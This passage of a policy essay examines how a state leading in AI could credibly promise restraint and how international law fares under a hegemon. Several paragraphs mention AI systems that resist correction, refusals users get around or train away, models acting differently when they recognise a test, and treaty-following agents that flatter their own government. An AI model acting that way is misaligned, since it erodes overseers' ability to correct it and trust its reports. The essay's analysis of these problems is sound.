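Sunk costs fail to reassure a rival because an aggressive state would accept them too. Suppose an American government could be either aggressive or restrained. An aggressive government would gain 100 from trampling the rival and a restrained one would gain nothing, but either would lose 20 if the rival launched a preventive war. The rival will attack unless it sees the government make a large sacrifice, such as scrapping bombers. A restrained government would give up at most 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would give up as much as 120, because avoiding the war would also let it gain the 100 later. It can therefore match any sacrifice a restrained government would be willing to make, so the rival cannot tell which kind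 of government it faces.

Spreading the payments out doesn't help. If the gesture cost 5 a year for four years whatever the government did, the total would still be 20, and the aggressive government would still be willing to pay it. In practice, it might stop paying as soon as it was dominant.

### A deposit the state could lose

A reducible cost is more promising because the state gets the money back only by behaving well. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, in which an independent third party holds assets belonging to the leading state.

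Suppose the dominant state promises not to abuse other states and deposits assets worth 50, which it loses if it breaks the promise. Breaking it for a gain of 40 would leave the state 10 worse off, so it would keep its word, but a gain of 60 would leave it 10 better off even after losing the deposit. The deposit deters the state only if it would gain less than 50 by breaking the promise.

The dominant state must also be unable to take the deposit back. If it had an even chance of seizing back a deposit of 50, its expected loss would be only 25, and a gain of 40 would still tempt it. A state able to defeat a nuclear-armed country could probably seize the assets too. Patell and Guest partly answer this problem by suggesting that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so the state would have to strike its victim and the holder at the same moment.

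An aggressive government would pay the deposit as readily as a restrained one, so the rival can't infer the government's intentions from the payment. But the rival doesn't need to know them if the deposit is large enough to make trampling unprofitable. The same deposit would also deter a more aggressive successor, as long as that successor valued trampling at less than 50.

The size of the deposit is a serious problem, because the gains from dominance might exceed any amount a legislature would approve. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts, but a government willing to destroy another country would probably accept losing them.

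Requiring the holder to return the assets on a fixed date would also be a problem, because an aggressive state could wait for that date and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely and indefinitely, while the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. But chips go out of date within a few years, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones, and it could withhold them when it was ready to break its promise. The alternative is a deposit that the state recovers some years after it reaches a certain level of AI. This would bind the state only for a time, but rivals could use that time to negotiate or catch up.

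### Making trampling impossible

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps after which the United States would find it very hard or impossible to trample anyone. It might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to do so, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them, even when the government asks.

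A guarantee like this would solve the power and type shift problems completely if rivals believed it. Patell and Guest describe four large obstacles:

- **Steering the AI.** When they wrote in February 2026, developers couldn't make AI systems refuse certain requests reliably, and users often found ways around the refusals.
- **Verification.** Rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and also satisfy themselves that no others existed. The first check isn't permanent, because someone with a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. The second might mean tracking most of the large computers in the United States.
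- **Dual-use inventions.** An AI that never touches weapons might still invent a sensor or a material that makes a first strike possible. Preventing that could mean giving up a lot of useful science.
- **Successor systems.** Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing the guarantee on, there would be only an 82 percent chance of its surviving 20 generations.

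The last obstacle creates a conflict with safety. A permanent guarantee requires an AI that nobody can correct, but developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. A government could also use this technique to make much worse rules permanent.

### Putting the rules into the AI

Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, such as Anthropic's published principles for Claude, since the United States has already promised it in the United Nations Charter. If developers could later remove the rule, adding it would only be a signal, though removing it might attract attention. Patell and Guest think the rule could become a guarantee only if developers overcame the obstacles above.

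*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends O'Keefe's proposal for law-abiding AI agents to international agreements. A state's agents would refuse orders that broke a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that its plan might breach and work out how a court could plausibly read them. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse if the risk was too high.

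One reason for a dominant state to bind itself is to reassure countries that are behind in AI. They might accept a promise to share AI's benefits, then see the leader abandon it once the gap had grown. AI agents that follow treaties might make such a promise nearly irrevocable. They would also help honest governments, because an AI that was loyal to its state but indifferent to law might break a treaty without being asked, and outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered it to.

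Evidence is mixed on whether current techniques are good enough. In 2025, experimenters anonymously entered AI-written briefs in a leading international law competition. Judges gave the briefs average to superior marks, and a few nearly perfect ones, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how lawyers identify customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. But further questioning showed that the models had relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profits.

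Newer models may well reason better about law, but that wouldn't by itself make them obey it. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that training can teach models to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might stretch a treaty in favour of its own government. If two rivals' agents did this, each side would accuse the other of cheating. The rivals could test the agents until both governments accepted the agents' conclusions, without worrying about how the agents reached them, but some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

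A government could also exploit the treaty's exceptions. The UN Charter lets a state use force to defend itself or another state that has been attacked. Patell and Guest note that the American government partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as defense of another country. If a government fed its agents false reports of an attack, they might help it use force against a rival while trying in good faith to follow the treaty.

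### Putting the rules into the chips

Rules in hardware would be harder for one government to change. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe AI chips that carry an extra security processor inside a tamper-proof case. The processor could report to other countries what the chip was doing, or stop the chip from doing it. The United States and China could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also test a sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been doctored and inspectors examined one in every thousand devices produced, they would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one doctored device.

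The chips could be set to accept new rules only when all, or nearly all, of the participating states had signed them electronically. A new president then couldn't cancel the agreement overnight, which would help with the type shift problem. The United States could still make chips without the processor, but others would have time to respond. The signature requirement could also backfire if a state secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips and then refused to sign any change, leaving itself the only state not bound by the rules.

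Chips are also bad at detecting what they are being used for. A chip could measure how much computing someone used to train a model, but Aarne and Petrie say it would have difficulty detecting that it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. The technology wasn't ready in 2025, and its developers thought then that it might take several more years. They expected commercial security chips to be too weak, because manufacturers design them to resist much less determined attackers.

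Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that such chips might support. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader could keep pulling ahead but would promise not to threaten other states' survival or nuclear deterrents. Under a balance of power guarantee, it would limit its own progress or share its best AI, so that no state fell far behind. The leader would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee. But under it, if the leader later invented an unforeseen weapon, other states might already be too weak to object. They therefore have reason to press for a balance of power guarantee while they can still bargain.

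### Congress, weapons and kill switches

Some of the measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* need no new technology. The United States could give important posts to people with a long record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or publish its rules for using AI in government. Regular diplomacy would also help a little. Rivals would discount friendly words, but years of meetings might let them notice if American intentions were changing.

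Patell and Guest would also give Congress more say over surprise attacks, because a president who ignored it would suffer more politically. Automated attacks might fall outside a new law as easily as outside the War Powers Resolution. A 2014 reform bill, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by machines might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The rules on covert action also leave a gap. The president normally has to tell Congress's intelligence committees before an operation starts, but in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight members, or wait until afterwards and explain why. Congress could set a firm deadline for that later notice.

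Even these mild steps could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly announced strict rules for weapons invented by AI, rivals might conclude that it was about to acquire such weapons.

A more radical idea is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. To reassure anyone, active shields would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, and rivals would have to be sure that the United States couldn't remove the restriction or secretly build ordinary weapons. The shields would also have to detect attacks correctly, even though the United States might fake an attack to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked.

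A simpler rule would be easier to check. A missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, so it would only have to detect its location. But the United States couldn't use that missile against the country even in retaliation, so it would be giving up some of its deterrent.

Automatic degradation would instead punish the attacker. If sensors detected an American first strike, for example, they might cut the power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest's precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so even an automatic penalty depended on governments to carry it out. A machine could impose the penalty without them, but it might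 also shut down American defences because of a false alarm or forged evidence.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these more radical arrangements today, and they aren't sure it should. They present the arrangements as options for when war seems close. A dominant China could use deposits, chips and restricted weapons in much the same way, but stronger legislative oversight would reassure nobody while the Communist Party controlled the legislature.

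### What middle powers could demand

Other countries can press for such commitments without waiting for the leader to offer them. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, Davidson imagines a future in which the United States produces 99 percent of the world's output. He thinks countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can still bargain because the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China.

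In the plan, which Forethought published, he wants them to insist on access to the best AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could offer to host data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Later they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access.

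Davidson also wants other countries to demand that any American superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, but Davidson admits that a truly binding version would require it to hand military and political power to AI permanently, with no ability to retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one. Checking this would be more like predicting who would win a civil war between the AI and the people trying to take back control than like inspecting a machine.

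The plan's main weakness is timing, because the middle powers' leverage is likely to shrink and few of their governments take superintelligence seriously yet. The threat to side with China is also hard to believe from democracies that fear China themselves. The middle powers have a free-rider problem of their own, since any country that carried out the threat would bear American retaliation alone, while the others shared any concessions it won.

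The plan would work differently if China were ahead. The Netherlands already withholds ASML's most advanced machines from China, so it couldn't threaten to stop selling them. It could offer to start selling them in exchange for Chinese commitments, but the sales would strengthen the country it was trying to restrain.

Anton Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, recommends a less confrontational approach. He wants middle powers to control bottlenecks, the sectors that AI progress depends on to have effects in the real world. If an AI designed a cancer drug, for example, someone would still have to run the trials and build the factory. Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at such work, and Leicht wants them to stop foreign investors from buying the relevant companies before governments realise how valuable they are. He would rather middle powers signed contracts with American AI companies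 than treaties with Washington, because the companies would then lobby to protect their investments abroad.

Leicht doubts that this would be enough. The United States would still have more leverage and a reason to build the same industries at home and cut out its suppliers. He thinks the only sure protection is for the middle powers to build their own frontier AI, which he estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. He doesn't expect them to do it. No finance ministry would want to fund a project with no clear way to earn the money back, and the project would at first need American chips and coding software, which the United States could refuse to supply.

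### How much reassurance would be enough

An imperfect promise can still prevent a war. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, China's leaders thought a dominant United States would be 40 percent likely to destroy their state, but they put the overall risk at only 6 percent because they doubted that it would become dominant. If they would attack only when the overall risk exceeded 5 percent, a package of modest measures that halved the 40 percent estimate would lower the overall risk to 3 percent and prevent the attack. If they were certain that the United States would become dominant, the same package would lower the overall risk only from 40 percent to 20, and they would still attack.

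A dominant state's promise to its rivals may not have to last forever. A rival that expected to catch up in ten years would need only ten years of protection. A temporary promise helps to prevent war, but it doesn't help much with hegemonic leadership, because a leader that stayed dominant would have to keep its word long after its rivals had lost the power to fight.

Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion. They think it would be very difficult for the United States to make a credible promise of restraint if rivals were sure that it would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use that advantage against them. Such a promise might need both a large political effort and technical breakthroughs. They consider it much more achievable while rivals are unsure about American abilities and intentions, as they are now. They recommend that governments compare restraint with alternatives such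 as keeping AI capabilities balanced between countries and not building superintelligence at all, but they don't claim that restraint is the best strategy.

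## International law under a dominant state

A dominant state could promise restraint in treaties, but someone would still have to enforce them. International courts have no police, and the Security Council relies on states to carry out any sanctions or military action it orders. The strongest of those states would be the hegemon, which would also be the state that most needed restraining.

### Why states usually obey

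The legal scholar Andrew Guzman gives three main reasons why states obey international law without a world government: reciprocity, reputation and retaliation. Reciprocity means a state keeps a rule so that others will keep it too. A government that mistreats prisoners of war, for example, puts its own captured soldiers at risk. Reputation matters because a state known for breaking treaties will get worse terms in future ones. Retaliation is a deliberate penalty, such as a tariff, for breaking a rule.

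Two trade disputes show how much the effect of retaliation depends on the size of the retaliating economy. In November 2003 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled that American tariffs on steel were illegal. The European Union threatened about $2.2 billion in retaliation, and President Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. Antigua and Barbuda, which has about 100,000 people, also won a case against the United States, over online gambling. In 2007 the WTO allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antiguans, and the United States didn't open its market. If AI made one state self-sufficient and far richer than everyone else, most countries would have as little leverage over it as Antigua had over the United States.

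Reciprocity would weaken as a reason to obey international law, but more for some rules than for others. A state that fought with robots would have no captured soldiers to worry about, so it would have less reason to treat prisoners well. It would still have diplomats and airliners abroad, and would probably keep the rules that protect them. Its reputation for compliance would matter less if it needed few new agreements.

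Domestic courts can also make a state obey international law, and they don't depend on foreign power. In 1900 the US Supreme Court ordered the government to compensate the owners of two Cuban fishing boats that the navy had seized in wartime, because customary international law protected such boats. But it indicated that Congress or the president could override customary law. In August 2008 Texas executed a Mexican prisoner despite an International Court of Justice judgment requiring it to review his death sentence. The Supreme Court had held earlier that year that Texas could ignore the judgment because Congress had passed no law to enforce it.

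Finally, a government may obey a rule because it doesn't consider breaking it. In *Imperial International Law*, Krisch (2004) gives the example of colonial rule, which he thinks a great power today would reject without weighing the consequences. This would be the most reassuring kind of compliance, because it could outlast the leading state's need for other countries. However, President Trump's demand for Greenland in 2026 suggests that a norm against taking territory can weaken within a generation.

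### How hegemons use law

Vagts (2001), in *Hegemonic International Law*, asked what international law would look like if one state dominated. He thought the hegemon would still want law, because weaker states need to know what it expects of them and traders need rules. But the hegemon would have to abandon or weaken the principle that states are equal, along with the rule against intervening in other states' affairs.

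One of his examples is a 1903 treaty in which Cuba gave the United States "the right to intervene for the preservation of Cuban independence". The treaty also let the United States intervene to maintain an adequate government but didn't define "adequate", so in practice the stronger party decided what the word meant. American troops occupied Cuba again from 1906 to 1909.

Customary law depends on what states generally do, and this also favours the strongest state. Vagts argues that a hegemon can prevent a custom from forming by not taking part. If it breaks an existing custom, other states may treat the breach as the start of a new rule, whereas the same act by a small state would only be a violation.

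Nico Krisch compares several periods of dominance and finds that hegemons usually use international law where it suits them, while withdrawing from the parts that constrain them and filling the gap with their own domestic law. Nineteenth-century Britain took part in more international arbitrations than any other country, but it resisted treaties on naval warfare, where it was strongest. By January 2004 the United States had joined 60 percent of the widely ratified treaties concluded since the Second World War, compared with an average of 79 percent for other states and 93 percent for the other members of the G8, a group of large economies.

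Domestic law lets a hegemon set rules for others without accepting them itself. The US Congress has set standards for foreign governments on matters such as drugs, terrorism and human rights. The president reports each year on whether they meet these standards, and a bad report can lead to sanctions. No foreign government has a similar power over the United States.

A hegemon that abandons international law loses the willing obedience that legitimacy brings, so it has to spend more on enforcement. Krisch concludes that only a state with extreme superiority is strong enough to abandon international law on a large scale.

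AI could change that calculation by making enforcement cheaper. Suppose a hegemon can impose a rule by force for $500 billion a year. A treaty would cost it $400 billion, of which $100 billion is for enforcement and $300 billion is the cost of the limits it accepts in return. If AI halved the cost of enforcement, force would cost $250 billion and the treaty $350 billion, so the hegemon would save money by abandoning the treaty.

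A contributor to Verfassungsblog argues that recent American practice already goes further than the selective withdrawal Krisch described. If so, the United States has done this without the extreme superiority that Krisch's argument requires. A government may misjudge what it can do without harming itself, or may not care much about harm that its successors will bear.

### Privileges for the strongest

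*Great powers and outlaw states* (Simpson, 2004) traces how an order based on equal sovereignty has, since the early nineteenth century, also included great powers with special rights and "outlaw" states that other countries treat as having fewer. The clearest of these special rights is the Security Council veto. When smaller states objected to it at the founding conference of the United Nations in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show them that rejecting the veto would wreck the Charter, and they gave in. Any of the five permanent members can block an amendment to the Charter, including one that would remove its veto.

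The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block one another, so no single state controls the council. The historian Perry Anderson therefore goes too far when he argues, as set out in New Left Review's *The Laws That Rule Us*, that the phrase "sovereign equality" hides a completely hierarchical world. Still, the veto creates a lasting inequality in which states the council can penalize for illegal wars. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the council made it pay compensation out of its oil revenue, and Iraq had paid about $52 billion when it finished in 2022. The council could never have imposed this on the United States for invading Iraq in 2003, because the United States would have vetoed it.

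The council has also made laws that bind other states. At the time of the September 11 attacks in 2001, only four states had joined the existing treaty against financing terrorism. Seventeen days later, the council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to stop the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists shelter and tighten border controls. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, but did not restrict the permanent members' own nuclear weapons. These duties have no end date, and UN Charter obligations override a state's obligations under other treaties, as Scott (2020) notes in *Imperial Overstretch of International Law*.

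Both resolutions dealt with real dangers, and negotiating new treaties would have taken years. But according to *Hegemonic International Law Revisited* (Alvarez, 2003), Resolution 1373 protected the rights of accused people less than the existing treaty did. Under a related programme, the council froze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban. In mid-2002 the list had roughly 200 people on it. The United States had nominated the great majority of them, and there were complaints that it hadn't explained why. From December 2002, governments could let listed people have money for food unless the council's sanctions committee objected within 48 hours.

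In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU measures freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, because he had had no chance to answer the evidence against him. The next year the council created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and it removed Kadi from the list in 2012. European judges could do this because the council needed European governments to freeze the money. A hegemon that could freeze money everywhere by itself would have less reason to give way to a court.

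### Nicaragua against the United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and in early 1984 the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the ICJ that April. Three days earlier, the United States had announced that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes with Central American countries, although it had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice of such changes. The court ruled in November that it could hear the case.

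The United States argued its side on jurisdiction, but in January 1985 it refused to take part in the merits stage, where the court would decide whether the United States had broken the law. Its officials said that the dispute was political and that the court should not judge an ongoing armed conflict. They also said that Nicaragua was arming rebels in El Salvador and that the United States was defending El Salvador. In October the United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

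On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had illegally intervened in Nicaragua and used force against it, and that it owed compensation. The American, British and Japanese judges dissented. The court accepted that some weapons had reached El Salvador from Nicaragua, at least until early 1981, but found that this was not an armed attack that would justify self-defence. But it also held that the United States was not responsible for the Contras' crimes, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the Contras committed them.

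A state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did this after winning its case against the United States, which vetoed resolutions calling for compliance in July and October 1986. Each had 11 votes in favour and 3 abstentions. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but it has no power to enforce judgments. Congress approved another $100 million for the Contra rebels that year. Americans living in Nicaragua asked a US court to stop the funding, and an appeals court dismissed their suit in 1988. Nicaragua never received compensation, and a new government with American support dropped the claim in 1991.

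The judgment did shape later law. In 2003 the ICJ drew on the judgment's reasoning about self-defence when it rejected American justifications for attacks on Iranian oil platforms. In 2007 it used the judgment's "effective control" test to decide whether Serbia was responsible for the actions of Bosnian Serb forces, although the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had preferred a looser test. *The Contested Authority and Legitimacy of International Law* offers an explanation for this kind of influence. A powerful state may be unable to impose its own reading of the law because the people who decide which readings are credible work in many countries.

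The United States sued Iran at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1979 for holding American diplomats hostage. Iran refused to take part and lost. China refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration, which it lost in 2016. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain now accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Great powers therefore seem reluctant to let foreign judges decide important cases, whatever their form of government.

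### A ban on dangerous AI

Suppose a leading state wants to prevent other countries from training AI systems above some size, because such a system might escape control or help terrorists make a plague. International law gives no state the right to impose this ban alone. The leader could issue a decree anyway and threaten to destroy any data centre used to violate it. It could instead propose a treaty that limits every country, including itself, but leaves enforcement to the leader. Or the treaty could have a body shared by all members carry out inspections and an independent court settle disputes.

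The difference appears when someone breaks the rule or makes a false accusation. Brazil stands for any weaker country in this comparison.

| Event | Decree exempting the leader | Treaty the leader enforces | Treaty with shared inspectors and a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil trains a banned system | The leader stops it | The leader stops it | Inspectors report it, the court rules, members act |
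| The leader wrongly accuses Brazil | Brazil can only plead | Brazil can cite the treaty, but the leader decides | Brazil can win in court |
| The leader trains a banned system | No rule applies | The leader judges itself | The court can rule against it, but others may be unable to stop it |

The rule of law requires at least that rules also bind those who make them and that a neutral party settles disputes. By this standard, the decree is rule by the leader, even if the leader keeps it clear, predictable and moderate, because other countries would still live under a power they couldn't control. If the Security Council adopted the decree, as it adopted Resolution 1540, the decree would become legally binding but still exempt the leader. If the leader were the United States or China, it would also need the other not to veto the decree.

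The leader-enforced treaty is still rule by the leader in the cases that matter most, those in which the leader is accused or makes the accusation. It resembles the Cuban treaty of 1903 in that respect. It looks much fairer than the decree, since it has one limit for everyone and other countries have agreed to it. It would be somewhat better, because the leader's critics at home and abroad could point to a written promise.

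Only a treaty with shared inspectors and a court could amount to the rule of law, and only if the leader obeyed judgments against itself. The United States' refusal to comply with the judgment in the Nicaragua case suggests that it might not. A good treaty would at least stop any state from vetoing its own punishment, as the Baruch Plan would have done for atomic weapons, and require several years' notice before any state could leave. Other members would still need some way to punish a leader that ignored the court. Without one, the treaty would do little more than give them a trustworthy account of what the leader had done.

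A dominant state might decree a ban on other countries training powerful AI systems. If one badly built system could kill millions of people, an effective ban might be better than waiting ten years for a fair treaty, even if the ban is unfair. But it wouldn't remove the danger from the dominant state's own laboratories, where the most powerful systems would be. It would also give rivals a strong reason to train in secret before the dominant state could stop them. An emergency ban would be easier to defend if it expired after a year or two unless other countries agreed to a treaty.

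### What AI could add

AI could make such a treaty easier to monitor. Inspectors could use it to search satellite images, electricity records and chip shipments for signs of a hidden data centre. But even a good detector can produce more false accusations than true ones when violations are rare. Suppose 2 of the world's 100 large data centres are breaking the rule, and an AI system catches 90 percent of violators but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest sites. On average it would flag 1.8 violators and 4.9 honest sites, so almost three-quarters of its accusations would be false. Inspectors would have to check each accusation before anyone acted on it.

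Poor countries could gain a lot from cheap legal help from AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a United Nations study of some of the main international efforts to govern AI. The seven rich countries of the G7 had joined all of them, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. A small foreign ministry could use AI to read draft treaties, prepare claims and identify countries that shared its interests. It would be safer using a model it could run itself, because the leader could cut off access to its own models during a lawsuit. Chesterman also thinks AI is moving power from governments to companies, so small states may need the same help against companies.

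American newspapers had reported the CIA's part in mining Nicaragua's harbours before Nicaragua sued the United States, so better evidence wouldn't have changed much. Nicaragua had no way to penalise the United States. AI provides one only if other countries control it or the dominant state has already built its own systems to obey treaties.

AI couldn't consent to agreements on behalf of governments, but it might help them find terms they could accept. It might also judge disputes more consistently than people do, but a country such as Brazil would have little reason to trust an AI judge that the dominant state had trained. Countries could build one together and test it on past cases, but they would still have to agree on what counted as a fair decision, which is also most of the difficulty in choosing human judges.

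### Law without American backing

*The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order* (Hakimi and Cogan 2025), an essay in the American Journal of International Law, argues that American power and international law have supported each other since 1945, although each has also undermined the other at times. International law can give a powerful state the authority it often lacks, and the state can put the law into effect, which the law can't do on its own. The essay argues that lawyers are wrong to think of law and power mainly as opponents.

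They describe four features of the order that resulted:

- States conducted an unusual share of their relations through law.
- They worked through permanent institutions. In the 2022 fiscal year alone, the United States gave more than $21 billion to 179 international bodies.
- The order protected states as states, including their borders. American alliances, aid and military training did much of this work.
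- International law regulated matters that governments had once treated as their own business, such as human rights, health and the environment.

Hakimi and Cogan see serious signs of strain in all four, and don't name anything that is sure to survive, not even the habit of using law. They would prefer a much smaller American role in the world. They assume that American power is declining and don't try to explain why, and they don't predict in detail which rules would go first.

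The evidence so far is mixed on whether international law can work without American support. The WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. More than 50 members, including the European Union and China, have joined a substitute. A treaty to protect life in the high seas came into force in January 2026 although the United States had not ratified it. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they fear Russia. Countries give up weapons more readily when they feel safe, and American protection helped them feel safe.

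Review of Democracy's *The Difficult Target* (2026) argues that if every major violation could end international law, it would have ended many times already. States also make law to do things, such as fly aircraft across borders. Such rules seem most likely to last, because a state that ignored them would immediately lose something it wanted.

Hakimi and Cogan write about power spreading among more states, whereas AI might concentrate it. Their argument still applies, since it implies that a new hegemon would reshape international law to suit itself. The United States would probably keep strong protection for patents and investors. China would be more likely to keep strong rules on sovereignty and weaken the rules that let outsiders judge how a government treats its own people.
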